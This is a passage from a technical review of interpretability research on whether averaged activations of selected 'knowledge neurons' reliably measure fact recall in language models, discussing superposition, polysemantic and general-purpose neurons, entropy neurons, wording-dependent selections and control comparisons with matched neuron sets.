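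Many neurons also add a constant, called a bias, before the nonlinearity. In the toy model that Ivanitskiy and colleagues analyse, a small negative bias pushes the interference on absent features below zero, where the ReLU removes it. This only partly corrects a neuron-set score. With a bias of −2.12 in the example, the expected activation falls to 0.18 without the fact and 0.27 with it. The baseline is much lower, but increasing the number of active features $k$ from 50 to about 69 now raises the expected activation as much as the fact does. This happens because only unusually large sums exceed the bias, and these quickly become more common as $k$ grows.

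### Gated neurons

In a gated MLP, the activation is the product of a gate value and a linear value. Suppose that unrelated features affect the two values independently, each with mean zero and standard deviation 2.12. The linear value is then as likely to be negative as positive, so the expected activation without the fact is zero for any $k$, and unrelated features no longer add a baseline. If recall adds 0.5 to both values, the expected activation is about 0.56 (with ReLU standing in for Swish). Unrelated features now amplify this signal, and with $k = 88$ the same recall gives 0.70. Gated activations also vary more. Without the fact, the mean of four gated neurons has a standard deviation of 1.6, compared with 0.62 for four ReLU neurons.

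The baseline returns if the gate and linear inputs tend to rise together. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (Shabalin and Piotrowski, 2026) reports that the two input vectors of a gated neuron are approximately orthogonal. This makes a low correlation between the inputs plausible but doesn't guarantee it, because the features that drive them may occur together. A correlation of 0.1 would produce a baseline of about 0.23.

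The average score without the fact is also nonzero if the researcher doesn't average the signed product. The formula in the KN Scores study, taken literally, uses only the gate value, which with Swish has an expected value of about 0.66 without the fact. A researcher could instead average absolute values to keep neurons of opposite sign from cancelling, but in the example this gives 1.43 without the fact and 1.95 with it.

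There is a further difficulty with strongly active gated neurons. Shabalin and Piotrowski point out that such a neuron is approximately bilinear, because Swish hardly changes a large positive input. If $p_{ij}$ and $q_{ij}$ are the neuron's gate and linear weights for feature $j$, then

$$h_i \approx \sum_j \sum_l p_{ij}\,q_{il}\,f_j f_l$$

The activation is now a sum over pairs of features. Some pairs combine the fact with an unrelated feature, and there is no natural way to assign their contribution to either the signal or the interference.

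### Correlated features and uneven weights

The assumption of independent weights is probably the least realistic, because training adjusts the weights to the features that occur together. As Shi and colleagues explain, features that often occur together may need separate directions or may help reconstruct one another. Interference on ordinary text may therefore be lower than the formula suggests. But researchers often test models on artificial prompts. For example, the KN Scores study put a sentence about Carl Sagan's employer before a question about the author of *Middlemarch*. Training puts little pressure on a model to limit interference between features that almost never occur together.

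Features can also correlate with recall. A feature for Irish places may be active whenever the model recalls that Dublin is the capital, but also when the text is about Irish rivers. On the prompts used for selection, its contribution rises and falls with recall, which makes the score look more accurate. The error appears only on a prompt about Ireland that doesn't call for the capital.

The normal distribution is another idealization. Hu, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Knowledge in Superposition*, measured how far the hidden-layer activations for different facts overlap in GPT-2, GPT-J, Pythia and several versions of Llama. They first corrected the activation vectors for neurons that tend to be active together, a step known as whitening. If $u$ and $v$ are the whitened vectors for two facts, the overlap is

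$$\frac{u \cdot v}{\lVert u \rVert^2}$$

The overlap between two whitened vectors is 0 when they are at right angles and 1 when they are the same. In every layer examined, the overlaps had a mean of zero, a sharp peak at zero and heavy tails. The overlaps were smaller in larger models.

This supports the assumption that interference has zero mean but counts against the assumption that it is normally distributed. Heavy tails mean that most pairs of facts barely interfere but a few interfere strongly. Suppose each unrelated feature has a 1 percent chance of a weight of 3 or −3 on a neuron and otherwise has no effect. The standard deviation is still 0.3, but one such feature can move the mean of four neurons by 0.75, which is more than the fact contributes. The problem may be worse for a neuron-set score than Hu and colleagues' results suggest, because they found this pattern in whitened activations,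 while the score uses raw activations, which keep the shared responses that whitening removes.

### Evidence from real neurons

In *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023) gave the first detailed evidence of superposition in language models. They trained classifiers that could use only a few neurons, in Pythia models of 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. In one test, they took 21 two-word phrases such as "prime factors" and looked for neurons that respond to the phrase but not to either word in other combinations. They found many that did so almost perfectly.

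On a much wider range of text, the same neurons responded to a huge variety of unrelated phrases. One neuron in the smallest model responded to both "prime factors" and "International Coven". Across 10 billion tokens of text, 16 of its 20 strongest activations were on a fragment of German words beginning with "Schönhe". On the original test data, a score based on this neuron would have seemed an excellent measure of whether the tested phrase was present.

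But Gurnee and colleagues also found a case in which combining polysemantic neurons works very well. Three neurons in one layer respond to "social security", and each responds at least as strongly to other inputs. Yet their sum separates "social security" almost perfectly from every other observed combination of tokens. The formula suggests that this is partly because there is little interference. Only one two-word phrase can end at a given token, so $k$ is close to 1, and with the earlier value of $s$ the interference in a mean of three neurons is only $0.3\sqrt{1/3} \approx 0.17$. The three neurons also have no other phrase in common. Questions about facts are harder, because features for the subject, the relation, the topic and the format may all be active at the same token.

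Shi and colleagues describe a theoretical construction by Hänni and colleagues that illustrates this dependence on other features. Each ReLU neuron has connections of weight 1 to a random selection of features and a bias of −1, so it becomes active only when at least two of its features are present. To detect the combination of "Ireland" and "capital", one averages the neurons connected to both. With no other features active, the average is 1 when both are present and 0 otherwise. If 50 other features are also active, and each neuron has a 2 percent chance of being connected to each of them, the expected average is 2 with both features, 1 with only one of them, and 0.36 with neither, regardless of how many neurons are averaged.

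Gurnee and colleagues found neurons that activate for the names of athletes who play a particular sport. They found from the average activations for every token in the vocabulary that most of these neurons respond to words about the sport in general, so activation on a name is not enough to show that the model is recalling which sport the person plays. The hockey neuron appeared to be a neuron for Canada. Someone who used it to measure whether the model recalls that a person plays hockey could get a high score from a text about Canada.

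In the middle layers, they found neurons that seem to respond only to a broad context, such as French text or code in the Go programming language, although they stress that it is hard to prove a neuron responds to nothing else. Their analysis of the weights suggests that superposition is much more common in the first quarter of the layers. The two neurons that Dai and colleagues found for the Irish capital are in upper layers, where contamination may be milder.

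Later studies of larger models are broadly consistent with this. *NeuronScope* (2026) examined the text that activates one neuron in the fifth layer of Llama-3.1-8B and found several well-separated clusters of meaning. Shabalin and Piotrowski tested how easily one can tell apart the texts that activate different units of Gemma 3 4B. Neurons did about as well as transcoder features when the test used only the strongest activations, but noticeably worse when it sampled from the whole range. A mean includes moderate activations as well as strong ones, so it covers the range where neurons are least specific.

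Shabalin and Piotrowski also tried to detect 1,500 two-word phrases. Neurons ranked text with the phrase above text without it almost perfectly, with an average score of 0.988, where 0.5 is chance. But the text on which the selected neuron was most active almost never contained the phrase. As with "prime factors", a neuron can separate the examples in a test set very well even though it responds most strongly to something else.

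Arora and colleagues found that many of the neurons their method selected for subject–verb agreement have descriptions that fit the task, such as singular nouns or words that come before forms of "be". Good selection evidently favours relevant neurons. But one of these neurons has positive activation on the English pronoun "it" and negative activation on various Russian nouns and pronouns. It is relevant to the task, but its activation has more than one possible cause.

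Part of what researchers measure as polysemanticity may come from words with several meanings. *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* (2026) tested neurons on such words. It found that about 57 percent of the pairs of activating inputs share a word form, for neurons that standard measures classify as polysemantic. These neurons may be responding to a word rather than to two unrelated concepts. This weakens the evidence for superposition but does little to make the score more accurate. A neuron that responds to the word "capital" will be active in a sentence about capital gains in Ireland, whether or not the model recalls Dublin.

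### The counting argument

A more general argument for polysemantic neurons is that Llama-3.1-8B presumably knows many more facts than it has neurons (about 459,000). If each fact needs at least one neuron, some neurons must be used for several facts.

*MLPs are Hebbians* (2026) strengthens this argument by constructing an MLP whose capacity depends on its number of parameters. With $W$ parameters, the block can store

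$$F = \Theta(W/\log W)$$

facts, where $\Theta$ means that the formula is correct up to a constant factor. The paper notes that models with one fact per neuron fall short of this scaling. One MLP block of Llama-3.1-8B has 14,336 neurons and about 176 million parameters. If the unknown constant were 1, its capacity would be roughly 9 million facts, or 650 per neuron. The constant may be quite different, and since the paper chose the weights by design, its result doesn't show that training stores facts in this way.

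The counting argument also concerns neurons on average, so it can't establish that any particular set is polysemantic. A model also may not need a separate feature for each fact. It could represent Ireland and the request for a capital separately and combine them to produce "Dublin". The selected neurons may then respond to the subject and the relation, with none specific to the fact. That would weaken the counting argument but make the problem of shared features worse. Shi and colleagues add that nobody has measured how much of a trained model's polysemanticity comes from a shortage of dimensions.

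Even where features must overlap, they need not interfere much. For $d$ directions of unit length in $m$ dimensions, the largest overlap between any two must be at least

$$\sqrt{\frac{d-m}{m(d-1)}}$$

With a million features in a layer of 14,336 neurons, the overlap between two feature directions in the ideal arrangement is only 0.008. If training reached this arrangement and someone measured the fact along its own direction, using every neuron in the layer, fifty other active features with random signs would produce interference of about 0.06, compared with a signal of 1. Ivanitskiy and colleagues prove that, for such ideal arrangements, a readout with a suitable negative bias can identify exactly which features are active if the number of active features is at most on the order of the square root of the number of neurons, here about 120.

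The large errors in the earlier examples therefore come mainly from reading so few neurons. The model's down-projection combines the activations of the whole layer, so the model can recall a fact accurately even when the score is heavily contaminated.

Shi and colleagues point out that counting is also not very informative unless one specifies how precisely the model can use each activation. Two neurons with ten distinguishable levels each could in principle mark 100 different facts. On this view, the level of an activation could indicate which feature is present.

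### Activation ranges

Haider, Rizwan and colleagues (2025), in *Neurons Speak in Ranges*, argue that different concepts occupy different ranges of the same neuron's activation. Their concepts are classes of text, such as business news or joyful messages. For each class they computed a neuron's mean activation $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, and assigned to the class the range

$$[\mu - 2.5\sigma,\; \mu + 2.5\sigma]$$

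A further experiment compared two ways of making a model fail on one class. The first set a group of neurons to zero, and the second set a neuron in the group to zero only when its activation fell within the range for that class. In Llama-3.2-3B, with four classes of news, both methods lowered accuracy on the target class by about 93 percentage points. Accuracy on the other classes fell by 66 points with the first method and 48 with the second. The second method also did much less damage to the model's predictions on ordinary text. Any method that leaves more activations unchanged should have some advantage, but the result suggests that the ranges contain some information about the class.

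How far this carries over to facts is uncertain. What Haider and colleagues call neurons are coordinates of a layer's output, mostly in the second-to-last layer, and these differ from MLP neurons in having no nonlinearity of their own. The ranges also overlap considerably in Llama. Comparing the classes in pairs on each neuron, they found these overlaps:

| Model and classes | Pairs overlapping by less than 25% | Pairs overlapping by more than 75% |
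|---|---|---|
| BERT, encyclopedia topics | 85.9% | 3.8% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, encyclopedia topics | 26.8% | 23.7% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, news topics | 17.9% | 28.1% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, emotions | 4.4% | 41.7% |

BERT had been fine-tuned for these classifications but Llama had not, so that training may partly explain the clear separation in BERT. Broad topics are also much easier to tell apart than two facts about the same country.

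If each fact corresponds to a range of activations in each neuron, averaging the activations discards much of the evidence. Suppose recalling Dublin produces activations near 1 in one neuron and near 2 in another, for a mean of about 1.5. Activations of 3 and 0 have the same mean, although neither is in the right range. Activations of 4 and 4 have a higher mean, which would count as stronger recall, although both may indicate something else.

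An alternative is to take the ratio of each activation's probability with recall to its probability without recall, and add up the logarithms of these ratios over the neurons. If both distributions are normal with the same spread and the neurons vary independently, the result is a weighted sum of the activations, so the usual kind of score needs only suitable weights. But if a neuron's activation range for the fact lies between its ranges for two other concepts, no weighted sum will work, because moderate activations are the strongest evidence of recall. Estimating the distributions also requires prompts on which the researcher already knows whether the model recalls the fact.

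Shabalin and Piotrowski found that neurons are most specific at their strongest activations, which suggests a simpler change. A score could count only activations above a high threshold. Four activations of 1 have the same mean as one activation of 4 and three of 0, but only the second pattern includes a strong activation.

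## What neurons selected for facts turn out to do

Other neurons besides polysemantic ones can raise a neuron-set score when the model isn't recalling the fact. Researchers who examined the selected neurons found that some respond to grammatical patterns, some contribute under only one wording of a question, and some are active on nearly all text.

### Polysemantic, broad and general-purpose neurons

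If a neuron in the set for (Ireland, capital, Dublin) is active on a prompt that doesn't require recalling the Irish capital, it may be polysemantic, responding both to the Irish capital and to, say, fragments of German words. It may instead have a single meaning broader than the fact, such as capital cities, and so be active for Paris as well. Or it may have a general function that has little to do with the topic, such as making common words like "the" more likely. All three kinds of neuron contaminate the score, but only the first does so because of polysemanticity.

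| Neuron | Prompts with a false high score | How to recognise it |
|---|---|---|
| Polysemantic | Texts with no connection to the fact | Its activating texts fall into unrelated groups |
| One broad meaning | Texts about related facts, such as other capitals | It is about equally active for every fact of that kind |
| One general function | Almost any text | It is active on most tokens, or the procedure selects it for unrelated facts |

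The remedy depends on whether a neuron is polysemantic or responds to one broad category. Splitting a polysemantic neuron's activation into separate features might isolate the feature for the fact, but it won't make a neuron for capital cities specific to Ireland.

Whether a neuron is polysemantic or broad depends on what counts as a single concept. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey, defines a concept as a reusable unit of information that one can identify in different contexts, and allows for concepts with no natural human description. A neuron that seems to respond to unrelated things may therefore respond to one concept that nobody has named. *NeuronScope* includes a neuron in Llama-3.1-8B that an earlier method described as responding to the names of certain US cities, including Corvallis, Auburn, Rolla and Orono. These are all university towns, but someone who didn't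 know that might well call the neuron polysemantic.

*GKnow* (Veloso and Schütze, 2026) distinguishes factual gender, as in "The woman is nice, isn't she", from stereotyped gender, as in "The nurse is nice, isn't she". Ablating the neurons most relevant to stereotyped predictions in Llama-3.1-8B and Olmo-7B also made the models much worse at factual ones. These neurons probably represent gender in general, which is the simplest explanation. But the ablation doesn't rule out that they are polysemantic, or that they help to produce pronouns of any kind.

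### The same procedure applied to grammar

In *What Does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to Do with Knowledge?*, Niu, Liu and colleagues (2024) studied grammatical agreement using the same procedure and thresholds that Dai and colleagues had used for facts. Their sentences came from BLiMP, a collection of sentence pairs that differ in one grammatical detail, such as "Carl cures those horses" and "Carl cures that horses".

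In BERT, Niu and colleagues found one neuron for singular determiners and another for plural ones. The procedure selected the plural neuron for every combination of "these" or "those" with a noun, and for no combination with "this" or "that". Setting this neuron to zero also made "both" and "several" less likely, although the search had not included these words. The singular neuron was less consistent. Another neuron turned up more often with "this" and "that", but they excluded it by hand, so the neat pair is partly a result of their choice. They excluded it because it also had strong attributions in 3 percent of the combinations with "these".

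To compare grammar with facts, they measured how similar the attributions were across prompts. Scale each prompt's pattern of attributions to length 1, and let $\sigma_1$ be the largest singular value of the matrix that has these $n$ patterns as its columns. The similarity is

$$R^2 = \frac{\sigma_1^2 - 1}{n - 1}$$

which is 1 if all the patterns are parallel and 0 if they are all at right angles. Six kinds of determiner agreement had values from 0.55 to 0.67. Among the six factual relations in the same comparison, the instrument that a person plays had a value of 0.68, and the other five ranged from 0.26 to 0.47. By this measure, the procedure localised grammar at least as well as most of these facts. The selected neurons for both were in the upper layers.

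Niu and colleagues concluded that MLP neurons hold "token expression patterns", regularities in which words appear together, and that these do not amount to knowledge. One piece of evidence is that suppressing the plural neuron also made the word "scattered" less likely, although "scattered" usually occurs with plural nouns but doesn't require one. The neuron therefore seems to reflect which words usually appear together more than the rule of grammar.

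This comparison shows that the procedure also finds small, fairly stable sets for predictions that involve no fact, so finding such a set for the Irish capital is weak evidence that the neurons in it store that fact. The comparison doesn't show what any particular neuron selected for a fact does.

Editing the agreement neurons also produced weaker results than attribution did, overturning at most 5.2 percent of BERT's choices between the correct and the incorrect form. The KN Scores study found far larger effects for facts, but it used much larger sets, so the weak effect may be specific to sets of one or two neurons.

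In LLaMA-2-7B, one neuron in the second-to-last layer appears in the lists of agreement neurons for singular nouns, plural verbs and masculine pronouns such as "himself". It may be a general-purpose neuron. It may also respond to spelling, since English singular nouns and plural verbs both usually lack a final "s".

### Different neurons for different wordings

The KN Scores study assumed that a model recalls a fact through the same neurons in every context. Chen, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Knowledge Localization*, tested a weaker version of this assumption, that the selected neurons stay the same when only the wording changes. For each fact, they selected neurons separately for every wording and calculated

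$$CS = \frac{\text{neurons selected for more than one wording}}{\text{neurons selected for at least one wording}}$$

If three wordings gave 20 different neurons altogether and two of them appeared under more than one wording, the consistency score would be 0.1. This measure is lenient because a neuron only has to appear under two wordings to count.

They then divided facts into consistent and inconsistent ones at a fixed threshold. These are the results with Dai and colleagues' attribution method. The last column, calculated from the others, is the average over all facts:

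| Model | Inconsistent facts | Mean score, consistent facts | Mean score, inconsistent facts | Mean score, all facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 44% | 0.21 | 0.03 | 0.13 |
| LLaMA2-7B | 60% | 0.21 | 0.04 | 0.11 |
| LLaMA3-8B | 84% | 0.16 | 0.03 | 0.05 |

The share of facts counted as inconsistent depends on the threshold, but the average overlap between wordings does not. In LLaMA3-8B, only about one in 20 neurons selected under one wording is also selected under a second, and even the facts labeled "consistent" have little overlap. For the fact that Christoph Ahlhaus was a mayor, merely changing "has the position of" to "holds the position of" produced clearly different neurons.

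Two other attribution methods gave similar results, and all three methods classed 77 percent of LLaMA3-8B's facts as inconsistent. But all three are versions of integrated gradients, so they may share its errors. A neuron that falls just above the selection threshold on one wording and just below it on another also counts as a disagreement, so the scores probably exaggerate how much the model's computation changes.

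A deletion experiment suggests that the disagreement is not all noise. Chen, Cao and colleagues zeroed the weights of the neurons selected for one wording of a fact and tested whether this erased the fact. For inconsistent facts in LLaMA3-8B, the success rate was 0.34 on the same wording and 0.04 on other wordings. For consistent facts, it was 0.28 and 0.30. Deleting the neurons for all wordings of an inconsistent fact raised the success rate on other wordings to 0.40 but more than doubled the model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts ordinary text.

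Under the query localization hypothesis, the selected neurons belong to the query (the particular wording) rather than the fact, and attention determines which of them become active. The supporting evidence is that weakening the strongest attention scores lowered the activations of a query's own neurons much more than those of neurons selected for other wordings.

If this is right, a score based on one wording partly measures how closely a new prompt resembles that wording. Two-hop questions phrase each fact differently, and that alone could lower their KN Scores.

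In a model like LLaMA3-8B, keeping only neurons that recur under most wordings may leave very few. It also favours general-purpose neurons, because a neuron that contributes to almost every prediction will contribute under every wording.

### General-purpose neurons in the last layer of GPT-2

In *Darkness Visible*, a single-author preprint, Balogh repeated the attribution on 20 factual prompts in the last layer of GPT-2 Small (124 million parameters). The paper describes 27 neurons in this layer with general functions. Seven are each active on roughly 80 to 90 percent of tokens, and more of the seven are active at once when the text is predictable. Another five make function words such as "the" and "and" more likely. The rest mostly suppress wrong candidates or respond to boundaries between clauses and paragraphs.

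On average, 7.3 of each prompt's 20 highest-ranked neurons belonged to this group, compared with an expected 0.18 if 20 of the layer's 3,072 neurons were drawn at random. Balogh acknowledges that this comparison is too easy, since general-purpose neurons influence many predictions and the attribution method ranks neurons by influence. More convincingly, eight of the 27 neurons each appeared in the top 20 for 16 to 19 of the 20 prompts. If the highest-ranked neurons stored particular facts, they should differ between a question about Paris and one about Jupiter.

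Niu and colleagues' published lists of agreement neurons in GPT-2 provide some independent support. They include 20 different neurons in the last layer, five of which are in Balogh's group, compared with the 0.18 again expected by chance. The same neurons therefore turn up in searches for both facts and grammar.

Balogh next set each prompt's top 20 neurons to zero. The probability of the correct answer rose by 8.0 percentage points on average, and rose for 17 of the 20 prompts. Balogh attributes this to the neurons pushing the model towards function words and away from an answer that attention has already supplied.

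This result is puzzling because setting a neuron with a positive attribution to zero should lower the probability of the answer, and setting 20 such neurons to zero could raise it only if they interact strongly. The paper doesn't specify whether Balogh ranked the neurons by signed attribution or by its absolute size. If the ranking used absolute size, the top 20 would include neurons that lower the answer's probability. Dai and colleagues' threshold excludes such neurons, so the rise of 8.0 points would then be weak evidence about knowledge neurons as they defined them. Zero is also an unusual value for a neuron that is active on most tokens, so replacing each activation with its average would have been a fairer test.

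In another experiment, Balogh took 160 factual prompts and added up the contributions of the layer's other neurons, of which there are about 3,040. For 18 prompts, the correct answer was among the ten tokens these neurons favoured most, but none of those 18 were among the 15 prompts about capitals. The last MLP block of GPT-2 Small thus seems to do little to recall capitals, though earlier blocks may do much more. Balogh found no comparable group of general-purpose neurons in the other 11 layers. Deeper models may have such a group in their last layer, as Balogh predicts, but the paper doesn't test this. These findings all concern one layer of a small model and are most relevant to neuron sets that draw heavily on a model's final layer.

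### Entropy neurons

A neuron can also change the probability of the correct answer without favouring any word. Stolfo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models*, explain how a few neurons in the last layer, called entropy neurons, do this. Before the output matrix turns the residual stream into a score for each token, the model divides the stream by a measure of its size. An entropy neuron adds a vector that the output matrix almost ignores but that makes the stream larger. The division then shrinks the scores of all tokens together, which makes their probabilities more even, as measured by entropy.

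Suppose that "Dublin", "Belfast" and "Cork" have scores of 4, 2 and 1 and that no other tokens matter. An entropy neuron that halves the scores has this effect:

| Token | Probability before | Probability after |
|---|---|---|
| Dublin | 84% | 63% |
| Belfast | 11% | 23% |
| Cork | 4% | 14% |

"Dublin" remains the most likely answer, but the model is less confident in it.

Stolfo and colleagues tested this account by replacing neurons' activations with their averages, first normally and then with the rescaling held fixed. In GPT-2 Small, holding the rescaling fixed hardly changed the effect on the model's predictions for 100 random neurons, but for six entropy neurons it removed a substantial part of the effect, and in some cases most of it. Stolfo and colleagues also found entropy neurons in several other models, including Gemma 2B and LLaMA2-7B. A researcher could use the same test to check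 whether a set of selected neurons includes entropy neurons.

Entropy neurons can enter such a set because the procedure selects neurons by their effect on the answer's probability. In the example, the neuron makes "Dublin" less likely, so its attribution is negative and the usual threshold excludes it. But if the correct answer were "Cork", the neuron would raise that answer's probability from 4 to 14 percent and have a positive attribution. An entropy neuron can also have a positive attribution for the leading answer if its vector partly cancels what other neurons have added, because this makes the stream smaller and the scores larger. The KN Scores study selected neurons only on questions that the model already answered correctly, which reduces the first problem but not the second.

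Stolfo and colleagues also describe token frequency neurons, which raise or lower each token's score according to how common the token is. These neurons could enter the set in a similar way when the answer is a common word.

The activation of an entropy neuron in the set affects the score for reasons unrelated to the fact. Stolfo and colleagues found that entropy neurons reduce the model's confidence when it continues a repeated sequence. If the sets in the KN Scores study contained entropy neurons, they could explain part of the rise in score after a false statement, which repeats much of the question.

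Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues (2025), in *Context Copying Modulation*, tested whether entropy neurons also affect the choice between memory and context. They gave five models prompts such as "Paris is the capital of Italy. Paris is the capital of" and recorded whether the answer came from memory, from the false statement or from neither. Replacing the entropy neurons' activations with their averages changed the source of the answer in only 0.1 to 1.0 percent of prompts. In each model, this effect was still larger than that of most of the 100 random neuron sets.

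Tighidet and colleagues concluded that entropy neurons inhibit copying from the context. Much of the evidence comes from answers that originally matched neither the context nor the model's memory. Ablating entropy neurons in Llama-3-8B changed 6.2 percent of these to the answer in the context, compared with 0.2 percent for random sets of neurons. Three other models showed smaller shifts in the same direction, and Mistral-7B showed none. Answers that originally came from memory are more relevant to recall. In Mistral-7B, ablating entropy neurons changed 2.2 percent of them to the answer in the context, compared with 0.6 percent for random sets, and Phi-1.5 showed a slight difference in the same direction. In the other three models, ablating entropy neurons changed no more of them than ablating random neurons did. It is therefore doubtful that entropy neurons generally favour memory over the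 context.

The results also depend heavily on the replacement value. When Tighidet and colleagues set roughly ten entropy neurons in Llama-3-8B to three standard deviations above their averages, the source changed in 99.5 percent of prompts. Such an extreme setting may well disrupt the model's answers in general.

### Discounting neurons that recur across questions

Neurons that turn up for many unrelated questions are easy to find by counting. Chen, Dejl and Toni (2025), in *Identifying Query-Relevant Neurons in Large Language Models for Long-Form Texts*, used such counts to correct the selection. They worked mainly with Llama-2-7B and turned each question into a multiple-choice question, so that the model could answer with a single letter. For each question, they kept the cluster of neurons that passed Dai and colleagues' attribution threshold. If $C$ is the collection of clusters, the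 inverse cluster attribution of neuron $n$ is

$$\text{ica}(n) = \log\frac{|C|}{|\{c \in C : n \in c\}| + 1}$$

The method multiplies each neuron's attribution by a weight that is smaller for neurons that appear in more clusters. With 552 questions, a neuron in 5 clusters would get a weight of 4.5, and one in 150 clusters would get 1.3. The method also removes "common neurons", which appear in more than 30 percent of the clusters. Many of these are in the top layer. Some favour "in", "and" and "to", others favour punctuation, and a few favour option letters such as "B" and "C" because the questions are multiple-choice.

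They tested the method on questions from six school subjects and on factual questions in six languages. After doubling the selected neurons' activations or setting them to zero, they divided the average change in the correct answer's probability on related questions by the average change on questions from other subjects or languages. A higher ratio means a more selective effect:

| Selection | Subjects, doubled | Subjects, zero | Languages, doubled | Languages, zero |
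|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dai and colleagues' method, adapted | 1.0 | 1.0 | 6.7 | 1.8 |
| New attribution without discount | 2.5 | 1.1 | 6.5 | 2.2 |
| Discount, common neurons kept | 2.8 | 1.8 | 10.4 | 8.5 |
| Discount, common neurons removed | 4.4 | 5.6 | 41.2 | 36.0 |

Removing common neurons produced most of the improvement, which suggests that general-purpose neurons had been a serious problem. But the ratio can become very large just because the change on unrelated questions is close to zero. It also can't detect neurons with a broad meaning. A neuron that responds to French text in general would look highly selective, because it would affect the French questions but not the Japanese ones.

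In a further test, Chen, Dejl and Toni came close to using the neurons' activity as a score. They pooled the neurons for each school subject and predicted the correct option on new questions from their activity alone. The predictions were right for 96 percent of the biology questions, 89 percent of the geography questions and 67 percent of the chemistry questions, nearly matching the accuracy of the model's own answers. The neurons' activity evidently contains information about which answer the model will choose. This falls short of measuring recall, because the model may reach an answer by elimination or guessing, and the activity would still indicate the chosen option.

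Even with the correction, the sets for different school subjects overlapped by 35 to 49 percent, compared with 2 to 13 percent for different languages. Chen, Dejl and Toni interpret the overlap between subjects as a sign of polysemantic neurons. Neurons that respond to a single broad feature, such as scientific vocabulary or exam questions, could also produce it.

How well the discount works depends on the collection of questions. If only a few questions among hundreds are about capitals, a neuron for capital cities recurs rarely and keeps almost its full weight. Adding many questions about capitals would make the neuron recur more often and lower its weight. But if the model recalls each capital by combining this neuron with one for the country, the discount would remove part of the mechanism that the score is supposed to measure.

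Polysemantic neurons are harder still to remove in this way. The discount depends on how often a neuron contributes to an answer, whereas the score depends on how active the neuron is. A neuron might help produce "Dublin" and also be strongly active on fragments of German words. It will appear in few clusters unless the collection includes questions on which those fragments affect the answer. Without such questions, it will keep a high weight, and German text can still raise the score.

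## Comparing the selected neurons with other neuron sets

Researchers can check for such contamination by scoring other neurons on the same prompts. If the score for (Ireland, capital, Dublin) is higher on one prompt than on another, they can compute the same average for neurons unrelated to Ireland. If that average rises by a similar amount, the original rise is poor evidence of recall. The KN Scores study made this comparison only for its interventions.

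The comparison costs very little. A single run of the model produces every neuron's activation, and in Llama-3.1-8B the 459,000 activations at one token fit in less than a megabyte. The researcher can score thousands of other sets from this record without running the model again. How much the comparison rules out depends on the choice of sets. The table lists them from the least to the most strict:

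| Comparison sets | Explanation that they can rule out |
|---|---|
| Drawn uniformly from the whole model | Neurons in general became more active |
| Matched in layer and in the mean and variance of activation | Highly active neurons in those layers became more active |
| Selected by the same procedure for other facts | Neurons that help to answer factual questions became more active |

### Uniform draws

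A uniform draw gives every neuron in the model the same chance of inclusion. It is usually too weak a comparison because the selected neurons are not typical. The neurons Dai and colleagues selected were mostly in BERT's upper layers. *NeuroActiSep* (Derogar Odolou, Nazari and Salehi, 2026) used a different method to select neurons in three larger models and also found most of them in the upper layers. If all four neurons in a selected set come from the top quarter of the layers, only about one in 256 uniformly drawn sets of four will also come entirely from those layers. The selection procedure also favours very active neurons.

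In the earlier ReLU example, raising the number of unrelated active features from 50 to 88 raised a neuron's expected activation from 0.85 to 1.12 without any recall. If most neurons in the model have weights a tenth as large as the selected ones, their expected activation rises from 0.085 to 0.112. The selected set therefore gains 0.27 and a uniform set about 0.03, so the selected set would beat nearly all uniform sets even though the model recalled the fact on neither prompt. Expressing the changes as percentages would help here, because both are 33 percent, but percentages work badly for gated neurons, whose mean activation can be close to zero.

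### Matching the layer and the activation level

A stricter control replaces each selected neuron with a random neuron from the same layer that has a similar mean and variance of activation. The variance is important because, in the toy model, the size of the interference determines how much a neuron's activation rises when more features are active. If $C$ is a large pool of matched neurons, the corrected score is

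$$D(x) = S(x) - \frac{1}{|C|}\sum_{j \in C} h_j(x)$$

When the model recalls the fact and 50 unrelated features are active, the expected score is 1.12 for the selected set and 0.85 for the matched neurons. With 88 unrelated features, the expected scores are 1.39 and 1.12. The difference is 0.27 in both cases, and it is zero when the model doesn't recall the fact. Subtracting the matched neurons' score thus removes the part of the selected set's score that depends on how many features are active. It doesn't remove interference specific to the selected neurons, such as a shared response to requests for a capital.

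Biologists use almost the same correction when they measure how strongly a single cell expresses a set of genes. *Decoupling epithelial-mesenchymal transitions from stromal profiles by integrative expression analysis* explains that sequencing detects more genes in some cells than in others, and that those cells tend to have high average expression of any gene set. Biologists therefore subtract the average of a control set with similar expression levels. *Elucidating the diversity of malignant mesenchymal states in glioblastoma by integrative analysis* sorts all genes into 30 bins by expression level and draws 100 control genes from the same bin for each gene of interest. This makes the control average comparable to an average over 100 random sets of the original size. *Wnt activation as a therapeutic strategy in medulloblastoma* also tests significance, using 100 random gene sets of the same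 size to set the score that a cell must exceed to count as enriched at the 5 percent level.

Researchers should use a separate collection of ordinary text, rather than the test prompts, to match control neurons to the selected neurons by activity. If the control neurons are as active as the selected ones on the test prompts, they will have the same score by construction, and the comparison will remove any sign of recall along with the interference.

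Matching on ordinary text doesn't correct for the selection effect in the KN Scores study. That effect should make the study's selected neurons less active on two-hop questions even if recall is unchanged, but neurons matched on ordinary text have no such reason to be less active there. One could instead choose control neurons that are as active as the selected neurons on the single-hop questions but have low attribution, meaning they contribute little to the answer. The drop in their activity on the two-hop questions would estimate how much of the 8 to 13 percent drop comes from selection. Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, used a similar control for interventions, consisting of highly active neurons with a low estimated effect.

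Some neurons have no good match. If the selected set includes the most active neuron in a layer, any replacement from that layer will be less active, which makes the control too easy to outscore. Researchers should therefore report how closely the activation distributions of the selected and control neurons match. For gated neurons, a match in variance matters more than a match in mean.

### Sets selected for other facts

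Matched neurons have similar activity to the selected ones but different functions. The selection procedure can pick general-purpose neurons, like those that *Darkness Visible* describes in the last layer of GPT-2 Small. A set selected for another fact will probably also contain such neurons, but a random set rarely will. Comparing the Irish set with sets selected for other facts, on the same prompts, removes the contribution of neurons that take part in answering almost any question.

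The choice of other facts determines which other explanations the comparison can make less likely. The set for (France, capital, Paris) should contain neurons that respond to requests for a capital, and the set for (Ireland, currency, euro) should contain neurons that respond to Ireland. If the set for (Ireland, capital, Dublin) rises more than both, neither the relation alone nor the subject alone is likely to explain the result. Sets for facts about chemistry or football would leave both explanations open.

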